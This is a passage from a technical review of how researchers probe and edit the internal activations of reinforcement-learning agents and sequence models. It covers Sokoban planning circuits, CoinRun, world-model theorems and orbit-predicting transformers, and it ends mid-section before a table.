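In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a humanoid robot to climb stairs without seeing the terrain, so the policy has to infer the steps from the robot's movements and collisions. Linear probes on the last layer before the action, tested in separate environments, reached an R² of 0.76 for the body's forward and sideways velocity and 0.66 for the slope ahead. Neither quantity is among the policy's inputs, so these results are more informative than recovering a sensor reading would be.

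But reward alone did not produce these representations. During training, a second output had to reconstruct the robot's state and the terrain from the same memory that feeds the policy, so the designers had chosen what the network should retain. Pan and colleagues also trained a version on reward alone, which did worse at the task. Running the same probes on that version would show how much physics it had learned from reward.

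*Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation* comes closer to isolating what reinforcement learning adds. This 2026 paper compares two robot-hand policies with the same architecture. One was first trained by reinforcement learning with objects of varying density, while the other started from scratch. Both then learned from visual demonstrations. Linear probes predicted contact forces with less error from the first policy at every layer tested. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the greater variety of objects in the earlier training.

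In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), a policy handles a long box with a heavy object hidden inside. A linear probe estimates the box's centre of mass from the part of the network that the policy updates after each attempt. The estimate starts at the same value in every trial and moves towards the true position over successive attempts, much as the estimates of cube size improved in the OpenAI study.

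### Readable but unused

Li and colleagues warned that a network may not use a quantity that a probe can read. For example, the original paddle agent's activations could retain information about gravity from the pixels, which a probe could read perfectly, while the agent still sent the paddle to "distance v".

In PokeWorld, Tan and colleagues gave one model extra training targets from which each quantity was easy to work out. The probe's R² for mass rose from 0.10 to 0.48. They then measured the ratio of mass's effect on the model's forecast of a push to its effect on the real outcome. The ratio is 1 if the forecast depends on mass as the physics does, and 0 if it does not depend on mass. It rose only from 0.05 to 0.23, and the forecasts became no more accurate.

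The result for drag was even clearer. A probe could decode drag from this model almost perfectly on free glides, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would slide further.

### What a failed probe can mean

A linear probe can miss a quantity that is a nonlinear function of the network's activations. Suppose one neuron holds the ball's speed v and another holds its landing distance d. Test balls leave at 1 or 4 m/s and fall for 1 or 2 seconds, in all four combinations. Dividing d by v gives the fall time exactly, but the best linear probe reaches an R² of only 0.74. A nonlinear probe could do the division, but it would also have more capacity to memorise.

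The probe may also be reading from the wrong layer or at the wrong moment. In the PokeWorld model that predicts all the sensors, probes could barely read drag during contact. They did much better during glides, though still far worse than the recurrent network did on the raw data. Yet the model's forecasts of how far an object would glide depended on drag almost exactly as they should, with a ratio of 1.04.

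A network may also hold an estimate that is wrong. Pan and colleagues probed the stair-climbing policy for the slope ahead and got an R² of 0.66 against the true slope and 0.93 against the network's own reconstruction. Some of that difference is expected, because the reconstruction comes from the same activations. But a low score against the true slope can mean that the network's estimate is inaccurate rather than missing.

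Even failing to recover a quantity from the raw data doesn't prove that the information is missing. Tan and colleagues' reference network could not recover stiffness from the camera data (R² of −0.03), but a model that received only vision and learned to predict touch reached 0.43. The reference network received only the object's track, while the model received the full images, including how the finger moved.

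## Changing the network's internal state to see whether behaviour follows

Researchers test the "causal" condition set by Li and colleagues by writing a different value of a quantity into the network's activations. If the agent uses that quantity, its behaviour should change to fit the new value.

### Writing in a false value of gravity

Take the paddle agent that trained with gravity between 5 and 15 m/s², and its linear probe for gravity, ŷ = w·z + b. The smallest change to the activations z that makes the probe read a chosen value y* is

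z′ = z + (y* − ŷ)w / ‖w‖²

With w = (3, 4), b = 0 and z = (2, 1), the probe outputs 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. To make it output 5, the researcher subtracts 5 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.6, 0.8) from z. The new z is (1.4, 0.2), which gives 3 × 1.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 5.

Real gravity stays at 10 m/s², so a ball that leaves the 5 m ledge at 3 m/s still lands at 3 m. The table shows where the paddle should go instead.

| Gravity written in (m/s²) | Agent uses v√(2h/g) | Agent uses v(1.5 − 0.05g) | Agent ignores gravity |
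|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.45 m | 2.25 m | 3 m |
| 10 | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| 7.5 | 3.46 m | 3.38 m | 3 m |
| 5 | 4.24 m | 3.75 m | 3 m |

An agent that uses the correct law should miss the ball by 1.24 m when the researcher changes the encoded value to 5. Testing several values can also distinguish an agent that uses the law from one that uses a linear approximation. The probe's reading after the edit is not evidence, because the edit was designed to produce it. The researcher usually has to repeat the edit at every step, or the next camera frame will restore the true value.

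Any change of this size might disturb the paddle, so the researcher also needs to add random directions of the same length for comparison. The edit should also leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. With gravity still set to 5, the agent should move the paddle to 2.83 m for a ball at 2 m/s, which would show that it still responds correctly to speed.

Another method, often called activation patching, copies activations from a different episode. The advantage is that the network produced these values itself. Suppose the other episode has a ball at 2 m/s and gravity of 5 m/s², so the paddle goes to 2.83 m. If all later computation depends only on one layer, copying that whole layer into the 3 m/s episode would send the paddle to 2.83 m, whatever the layer represents. Copying only the part that supposedly represents gravity is a more useful test, because it should send the paddle to 4.24 m, which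 neither episode would produce alone. As a control, the researcher copies the same part from an episode with the same gravity as the 3 m/s episode but a different ball speed, which should not change where the paddle goes.

Ablation removes information by setting some activations to zero or to their average. If the researcher fixes the gravity signal at its average of 10, the paddle agent should play normally at 10 m/s² and miss at 5. As a control, the researcher ablates an equal number of other units. Ablation can show that the agent needs certain units, but it gives less evidence than the other methods about what those units represent.

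### Sokoban and an agent that computes before it moves

The main example of such edits in reinforcement learning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* studies a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent on this game. The agent is *model-free*, meaning its designers neither gave it a model of the game nor trained it to predict the next state. Its recurrent memory has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board. The network updates all three layers three times before each move, with each round of updates called a tick.

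The researchers asked whether the memory contains a plan, meaning a sequence of possible future actions. They trained probes to predict two things about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it.

The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer for a square depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers had to wait until the end of the episode to label it.

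For box pushes, a probe that always answered "never" would be right on about nine squares in ten. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1. For "up", it combines the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct with the share of true "up" squares it finds. The table shows the range of scores across the four directions for the middle layer, alongside scores for the same kind of probe fitted to the raw observation.

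| What the probe predicts | Squares it reads | Agent's memory | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushes | 1 | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 |
| Box pushes | 3 × 3 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Agent's steps | 1 | 0.82–0.83 | 0–0.23 |
| Agent's steps | 3 × 3 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |

The single-square baseline is easy to beat because it is hard to predict where a box will go from the raw contents of one square. The 3 × 3 baseline is fairer, and the memory still scores more than twice as high. Reading the neighbouring squares adds little to the memory's score, so the network seems to store the plan for each square at that square.

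### How the plan forms

When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the agent first planned a short route that would have blocked a corridor and then replaced it with a longer one.

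The researchers selected these levels as examples, but they also measured the improvement over 1,000 episodes. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each episode, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The F1 scores rose over those ticks, so the decoded plan came closer to what the agent eventually did.

The researchers also built levels in which the obvious first push seals off a corridor with another box and target at the far end. An agent that plans backwards from the far end should take longer to discover the problem when the corridor is longer. The agent solved at least half of the levels with no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps to reach that rate when it was 14 squares long. This result is better evidence than the pictures of changing arrows that the agent takes consequences into account, because the prediction could have failed.

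### Rewriting the plan

To test whether the plan controls behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long route. In one set of levels the agent has to walk to a distant part of the board, and in the other it has to push a box to a target. The agent normally takes the short route, so the researchers edited its internal state to try to make it solve the level by the long one.

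A probe has a list of 32 weights for each possible answer. The researchers added the weights for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They tested this on 200 levels of each type, made from 25 designs in eight orientations, and repeated every test with five trained probes and five random ones scaled to a similar size. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by the long route.

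| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained probes did better in every case, but some random probes also worked well. For the agent's route at layer 3, the random probes had an average success rate of 27.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 37.9. With only five probes, a spread that large means at least one succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. This is probably because an edit that merely disrupts the short route leaves the agent only the long one. The box result at layer 3 is therefore the most convincing, with a success rate of 80.6 per cent for the trained probes and 4.1 per cent for the random ones.

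The agent's later plan is further evidence. The researchers wrote a direction only at the start of the long route, but in the examples they show, the plan decoded after four steps followed that route well beyond the edited square, so the network had extended the route from the edit. Leaving out the "never" edits made success less likely, especially for the agent's own route.

Edits could also improve the agent's play. The researchers made 200 more levels with a corridor that the agent normally blocks, none of which it could solve without extra time. Writing "step into the corridor" or "push this box aside" into its memory let it solve levels it otherwise failed. Random edits were again needed as a control, because an edit that only delayed the agent would give it more time to plan. At layer 2, the edit to the box's route did no better than random edits, but the edit to the agent's route was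 highly successful.

### The same kind of edit on hard levels

The levels with two routes suit this test unusually well because the agent can still solve them after the edit. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent and tried similar edits on difficult levels from a standard collection, changing the agent's planned direction at individual steps. They made the smallest change that raised the probe's score for the new direction to a chosen value, and set the scores for the other directions to zero.

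| Quantity edited | Probe's F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box's direction | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent's direction | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case measure counts a success if any of the alternative directions works. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced it because the agent seemed to follow the edited box plan only when the push would not obviously make the level impossible. This allowance is reasonable, but it gives each edit several chances to succeed.

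The probe for the next box had a slightly higher F1 score than the probe for the agent's direction, yet editing the network's representation of the next box had less effect on behaviour. A probe's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether the agent uses the information the probe detects.

Edits to the agent's direction worked in over 90 per cent of the specially designed levels but only 7.1 per cent of the time on ordinary levels. In the designed levels, the agent had to walk to another part of the board, and the researchers blocked the short route throughout the episode. On ordinary levels, the plan for the boxes often determines where the agent must go, so changing the agent's plan alone may have little effect.

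Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. They suspected that circling gives the network time to improve its plan. When they replaced the circles with the same number of steps standing still, the agent went on to follow the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. Giving the network six extra steps to compute before it first acted removed about 75 per cent of the early circles. These results support the time explanation without relying on a probe.

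### From a probe to a circuit

A successful edit shows that a plan affects the agent's moves, but not how the network constructs the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of the same type of network to find out. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and a channel is a grid with one number per square. The team found that many individual channels represent a direction of movement. For example, high activity at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box to the right from there.

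The researchers classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as carrying parts of the plan. To test this, they erased what a group of channels had retained from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current observation.

| Channels erased | Number | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| All plan channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of plan channels | 37 | 41.3% |
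| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The middle row is needed as a control because erasing 59 channels might do more damage than erasing 37, whatever they contain. Erasing plan channels still did about four times as much damage when the number of erased channels was equal.

Direct edits to the channels changed the agent's action in 86.3 per cent of cases for box movements and 53.2 per cent for the agent's own movements. Taufeeque and colleagues compare these figures with 82.5 and 20.7 per cent for edits made with probes, and argue that the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The probe figures match the 2024 results from hard levels, whereas the channel edits seem to come from easier ones, so the small difference for boxes means little, though the larger gap for the agent's movements is harder to dismiss. Edits to the channels that hold the next action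 succeeded in 99.7 per cent of cases, but these channels feed the output almost directly, so that result is weak evidence of planning.

The weights between the channels explain how the plan grows. When the "box right" channel is active at one square, a small set of weights, called a kernel, passes that activity to the next square on the right, where the box would be after the push. Other kernels extend the route backwards from a target or turn it in a new direction. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which stops the route and can spread back along it, so that another route replaces it. When two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

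Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account with further edits. When they removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes remained active. When they made the negative activity at a wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. Over 512 levels, the same change stopped the network from retracting a nearby part of its route in 85.1 per cent of cases for channels that hold distant plans, and in 48.9 per cent for channels that hold immediate plans.

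The account also helped them repair a failure. Activity fades as it travels along a very long route, so the agent fails on boards much larger than the ones it trained on. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 raised the largest zigzag level it could solve from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. (To use larger boards at all, the researchers had to replace the network's output stage with a fitted one that chose the same action 77.9 per cent of the time.)

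Another edit showed that the agent normally prefers short routes because they connect first, and it does not seem to compare their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The agent chose the longer route. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter. Its behaviour alone might have suggested that it represents the total penalty for each route, since it loses 0.1 points per step and usually takes the shortest route.

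The two papers differ on whether the agent searches, meaning that it generates several plans and chooses the best. In 2024, the researchers concluded with low confidence that it does not, because they could not find a representation of each plan's value. In 2025, they found competing routes and a mechanism that chooses between them, and they likened the strength of activity along a route to an estimate of the route's value. But the experiment with two unfinished routes shows that this strength does not measure how much reward a route would earn.

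### An earlier edit in CoinRun

Researchers tried a related edit in 2020 on a network trained with PPO to play CoinRun. They used a saliency method to find features that responded to particular hazards, then changed the weights by hand to make the agent blind to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures.

| Version | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Other failures |
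|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to miss buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Failures at other hazards serve as a check on unrelated behaviour, and the buzzsaw edit barely affected them. The rise in the fourth column for the other edit may be because enemies can change direction. The buzzsaw edit had a smaller effect than making the buzzsaws invisible. When the researchers did that, the original agent failed at them in 32.2 per cent of levels. The edited network must therefore have had another way to detect buzzsaws. An edit with only a partial effect may have changed one of several copies of the same information.

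The same researchers found that features became easier to interpret when the agent trained on more levels. On average, two raters judged about 20 per cent of features interpretable after training on 100 levels and about 84 per cent after 100,000. The researchers suggested that varied training leads to interpretable features because it forces the network to generalise. They called the idea highly unproven, since the ratings were subjective and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on.

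The later Sokoban work is consistent with this idea but does not test it. Taufeeque and colleagues could interpret most of the channels in an agent trained on 900,000 levels, but they did not compare it with an agent trained on only a few levels. It is still unknown whether the relationship holds beyond CoinRun.

### Decoding without editing

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, make a similar claim about planning, but they don't edit activations. They built ForageWorld, a 96 × 96 grid in which an agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. The agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it, so it has to remember where things are. It trains with PPO and has a recurrent memory of 512 units.

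The agents first explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food. A statistical model of their choices showed that they preferred places they had visited recently and avoided those where they had met more predators. Agents without a recurrent memory did much worse. Linear decoders could also recover an agent's position 50 to 100 steps earlier or later, relative to its starting point.

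These results are good evidence of memory but weaker evidence of planning. If an agent keeps to familiar paths, a decoder could partly predict its future position from its present position and habits, even if the agent doesn't choose its moves by comparing possible futures. The researchers could test the claim of planning by writing a different future position into the memory and checking whether the agent goes there.

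During training, Simmons-Edler and colleagues also had the network predict its own position, so the position signal did not come from reward alone. When they removed this task, the decoders no longer performed above chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. The representation is therefore weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning produces by itself. The Sokoban agents had no such task.

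### Edits outside the network's normal range

Edits can create combinations of activations that never occur in normal play, so the resulting behaviour may reflect a malfunction rather than how the network usually works. In the first Sokoban study, very weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones reduced the success rate again. Editing more squares helped when the edits were weak but did harm when they were strong. The researchers attributed this to activations moving outside their normal range.

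Even changing the direction at one square can contradict the rest of the memory, because the next squares still contain the old route. Taufeeque and colleagues suggested in 2024 that such contradictions might explain some of their failed edits. They also found that the agent usually formed a better plan once they stopped forcing a bad one.

This problem affects failed edits more than successful ones, because a malfunction can easily prevent an edit from working but is less likely to make the agent follow one particular long route and finish the level. Success is weaker evidence when a test has few possible outcomes, as the random probes showed, so a more convincing test would have many, such as the paddle's exact position at several values of gravity written into the network.

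### From a plan to a world model

The edits to the plan in the first Sokoban study don't establish that the agent has a world model, because an agent could store a route without representing why it works.

The circuit is better evidence because its kernels encode where a box would be after a push, and its negative signals mark pushes that a wall would prevent. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these kernels and signals as parts of a transition model, a suitably limited claim. They could not interpret 21 of the channels or explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Small, apparently irrelevant changes to an obstacle also sometimes changed the agent's plan.

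In the first study, the researchers changed the board during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the agent formed a new route in the examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent changed its plan in three of the five examples. In the other two, it kept a route that still worked but was no longer the shortest. The researchers suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones.

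### Agents with a different architecture

The DRC network is unusually well suited to this kind of analysis. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and its kernels apply the same calculation at every square, so it can easily represent a push as a shift to the next square. A network that mixes the whole image into one list of numbers might solve Sokoban differently, or store the same plan in a form much harder to find.

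Taufeeque and colleagues found the same winner-takes-all mechanism and similar plan channels in four more DRC networks trained from different random seeds. Their 2024 paper also reports a causal plan representation in a ResNet, a network without recurrent memory. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports evidence of planning in a ResNet too, and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. But the detailed circuit has been found only in DRC agents playing Sokoban, and Taufeeque and colleagues warn that agents with other architectures or trained on other games may learn different algorithms.

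## Whether broad competence implies a model, and whether that model is the physical law

Researchers had to study one network's weights closely to find part of a model in the Sokoban agent. A mathematical proof that every agent with certain abilities must contain a model, whatever its architecture, would be far more general.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller follows a deterministic policy, which could take the same action in every state. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues prove a different theorem, about agents that can pursue many goals.

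### What the theorem assumes

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions without randomness.
- The agent accepts goals. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach this state, then take that action", or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth*, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
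- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0, the agent is perfect, and if δ is 0.9, it may succeed only a tenth as often as a perfect agent.

A world model here means an estimate, P̂, of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy alone determines such an estimate for every transition, with an error of at most

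|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Suppose the paddle agent can press a button that releases a ball with probability 0.3. A researcher who doesn't know this probability gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can move left first and then get at most k balls from ten presses, or move right first and then get more than k. The agent's first move commits it to one option.

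The chance of getting at most two balls is 0.38, and the chance of getting at most three is 0.65. A perfect agent therefore moves right when k is 0, 1 or 2 and left when k is 3 or more. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives the researcher an estimate of 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse option if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

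More presses make the estimate more accurate. Each press adds two subgoals, so ten presses give a depth of 21. The table shows the largest possible error for this button.

| Presses | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.014 |

The length of the goals an agent can handle tells us more about the accuracy of its model than a high success rate does. An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible must still encode the probability that the button works to within 0.014 if it can handle goals with 10,000 presses. For rare events, however, the estimate can be poor relative to the true probability. If the button worked only once in 1,000 presses, a perfect agent with 100-press goals could be wrong by 0.003, three times the true probability.

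The proof needs only a small set of these two-option goals, so the assumption about every goal is stronger than necessary. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violated this assumption, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

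### Agents outside the theorem

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that plans only one step ahead does not need a world model. Suppose one button releases a ball with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2. An agent that wants a ball at the next step only needs to know which button is better. It would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.50, so its choices don't usefully narrow down either probability.

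They don't prove a similar result for agents with a single task, and they note that fully determining the transitions requires the agent's policy for several goals. The original paddle agent has only one goal, to catch the ball, and an agent that only plays Pong also has one goal, so neither can be given the choices in the button example. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to most of the agents whose makers rely on training curves and saliency maps. Chapman's strategy shows that an agent can be good at one task without a model of it.

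*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first extension covers agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 0.5. The proof fails at 0.5 because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always does at least half as well as possible without knowing anything about the button.

Simpler goals are also enough. For example, the researcher can let the agent choose between getting a ball from one press and getting no ball from several presses. The probability of three misses in a row is 0.34 and of four is 0.24, so a perfect agent chooses three misses over one ball, but one ball over four misses. These two choices put the button's probability of giving a ball between 0.276 and 0.318.

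The second extension covers agents that can't see the full state, including most that use a camera. Cifuentes warns that this result is weaker than it sounds, because the goals refer to the true state and an agent could achieve one without knowing that it had. In the proof, the best agent moves at random after its first action, because it has unlimited time and will eventually reach the right states by chance. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if later success counted for less, as it does for any agent with a discount factor below 1. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent would not need to know the underlying world.

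### Information in the behaviour

An agent could satisfy the theorem with a lookup table. For the ten-press goals, the table would contain "right" for k = 0, 1 and 2 and "left" for every higher k. The number 0.3 isn't in the table, but a reader can work it out from the entries. The theorem guarantees a world model only in the sense that such numbers can be worked out from the agent's behaviour. The network need not have a separate part that stores the model or predicts the next state, and Richens and colleagues say their result does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. Probes and edits are still needed to find that out.

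A complete set of transition probabilities is also not a physical law. If the ball game had a finite number of states and no randomness, the theorem would imply that the agent must encode every transition exactly. But that encoding could be a list of millions of separate facts about how balls move when gravity is 10 m/s², with nothing about how they move when it is 5 m/s². Gravity can't be one of the state variables unless the agent can change it, because the theorem assumes that the agent can reach every state.

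A 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt does cover changes to the environment. It shows that an agent which adapts to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model. Comparing the two theorems, Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Tests with changed gravity are therefore more relevant to a claim about physics than tests with new goals are.

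### What an agent has to remember

An agent that must handle several environments may not know which one it is in. Suppose two environments require different actions in a state that looks the same in both, and near-optimal play leads to that state. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent close enough to optimal in both environments must arrive there with different memory contents in each.

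For example, gravity may be either 10 or 5 m/s², and the ball may disappear before the paddle has to move. A ball moving at 3 m/s lands at 3 m or at 4.24 m, and no single paddle position catches both. The agent's memory must therefore differ between the two cases. If gravity were either 10 or 8 m/s², the ball would land at 3 m or 3.35 m. A paddle at 3.2 m would catch either ball, so the agent would not need to remember the difference. Even when the memory must differ, it could contain a label such as "slow fall" instead of a value for gravity.

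To illustrate the theorem, Yamin and colleagues built a small grid called ForkWorld, in which a corridor leads to a fork with one exit above and one below. The agent sees its position and which exit it has to reach. The up and down actions work normally in one version and are swapped in the other. The agent can find out which version it is in only by trying to move up or down.

They trained six kinds of agent, eight times each. They then trained a small network to predict the agent's next position at the fork from its internal activations and its action, and compared its errors with those from always guessing the most common next position.

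| Agent | Success rate | Prediction error from activations | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN without memory | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| DQN with a short history | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent DQN, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent DQN, sees positions and actions | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| DQN without memory, receives the version | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent DQN, receives the version | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

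The agents with memory did much better, but the theorem explains only part of the gap. An agent without memory could succeed half the time by always choosing the same action at the fork. The trained one scored only 0.19 because it often hesitated at the fork or turned back until time ran out, which is a failure of training. The recurrent agents also had trouble with training, since even the one that received the version as an input reached only 0.78.

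A linear probe of the agents' activations supports the theorem's main idea. When the agents first arrived at the fork, the probe could not identify which version they were in. After they had tried an exit and come back, the probe's accuracy was 0.97 or higher for the agents with memory but 0.50 for the agent without.

Strictly speaking, though, the theorem doesn't apply to ForkWorld. It compares the agent with one that plays optimally from the start in each version, but nothing in the corridor reveals the version, so no agent can come close enough to that standard on its first visit to the fork.

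Yamin and colleagues also prove that if an agent's memory is sufficient to predict the values of certain test goals, it is also sufficient to decode the environment's local transitions. The assumption is close to the conclusion, because the value of each test goal depends only on the next state. The decoding results in the table fit this second theorem, but showing how much of the information came from training would require a comparison with an untrained recurrent network.

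### A network that predicts orbits

A network can predict what happens next very accurately without having learned the law behind it. The clearest evidence comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study of a transformer trained to predict the motion of planets. This sequence predictor takes no actions and receives no reward, so the results don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning agents.

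They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and gave the network the sequence of positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then asked whether the network had gone from Kepler's level of understanding to Newton's. Kepler described the shape of the orbits, while Newton explained them with a force that also accounts for many other kinds of motion:

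F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the star and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

To test this, they *fine-tuned* the network, continuing its training on a small amount of new data, to predict the force on each planet in our solar system from 1 per cent of the true values. The predictions were poor, even though the network only had to learn how the force changes with distance and which way it points. The researchers had removed the masses from the problem by scaling the forces in each orbit so that the largest was 1.

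They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. To find the law behind its predictions, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search found the correct law every time when the researchers applied it to a model that received the true masses and distances.

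That model had an easier task, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the mass is hard to infer from the planet's positions. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the network two true force values from each test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better. The strange formulas are good evidence that the network was not using Newton's law, but they don't show that it contains five strange laws, since a formula search will return a formula even for predictions that follow no simple rule.

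### The inductive bias probe

Predicting force is only one task, and a network might fail at it for some incidental reason. Vafa and colleagues therefore developed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. Unlike an ordinary probe, it measures how the network generalises from a few examples of a new task. (Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others.) It works like this:

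1. Choose the state that the network should have learned. For the orbits, it consists of the planets' relative positions and velocities and the masses.
2. Invent many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on this state. For the orbits, there were 100 tasks with 100 examples each.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each task.
4. Give every copy the same new inputs and record its answers.
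5. Check whether inputs with similar states get similar answers across the tasks, and whether inputs with different states get different ones. Compare the results with those of a model that receives the true state.

The orbit network did badly. It often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states and different answers for orbits with nearly the same state.

As a simpler example of the probe, suppose a piece moves left or right along a line of five positions, and the network is given only the list of moves. From the first position, "right" and "right, right, left" both end on the second. Each task assigns a random label, 0 or 1, to each position. A network that keeps track of the position should give the same answer for both lists. The *same-state score* measures how often it does so, and the *different-state score* measures how often it gives different answers for different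 positions. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Both are needed because a network that always outputs 1 would get a perfect same-state score.

Vafa and colleagues ran this test with several kinds of network and also applied it to the board game Othello, where the state is the board position. The untrained networks in the table had no training except on the small tasks.

| Network | Line: same state | Line: different state | Othello: same state | Othello: different state |
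|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Training clearly helped the LSTM on the line task. In Othello, the trained transformer did no better than the untrained one on the first score and worse on the second, although the trained networks' preferred moves were legal about 90 per cent of the time. Vafa and colleagues found that the trained networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A network can predict legal moves without telling such boards apart.

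A low score could also mean that fine-tuning failed to use something the network had learned. But networks with better scores also did better at new tasks that depend on the board, such as saying which player has more pieces. The probe also tests only the state the researcher proposes, so a low score doesn't reveal what the network learned instead.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. That network divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and starts with no information about which bins are next to each other. A linear probe on the trained network recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this poorly would struggle to calculate distances, let alone the forces that depend on them.

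Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler data, in which one planet orbits a fixed star. They gave the networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They varied the *context length*, the number of past positions the network receives. The table gives the approximate R² of linear probes for the force and for the shape of the ellipse.

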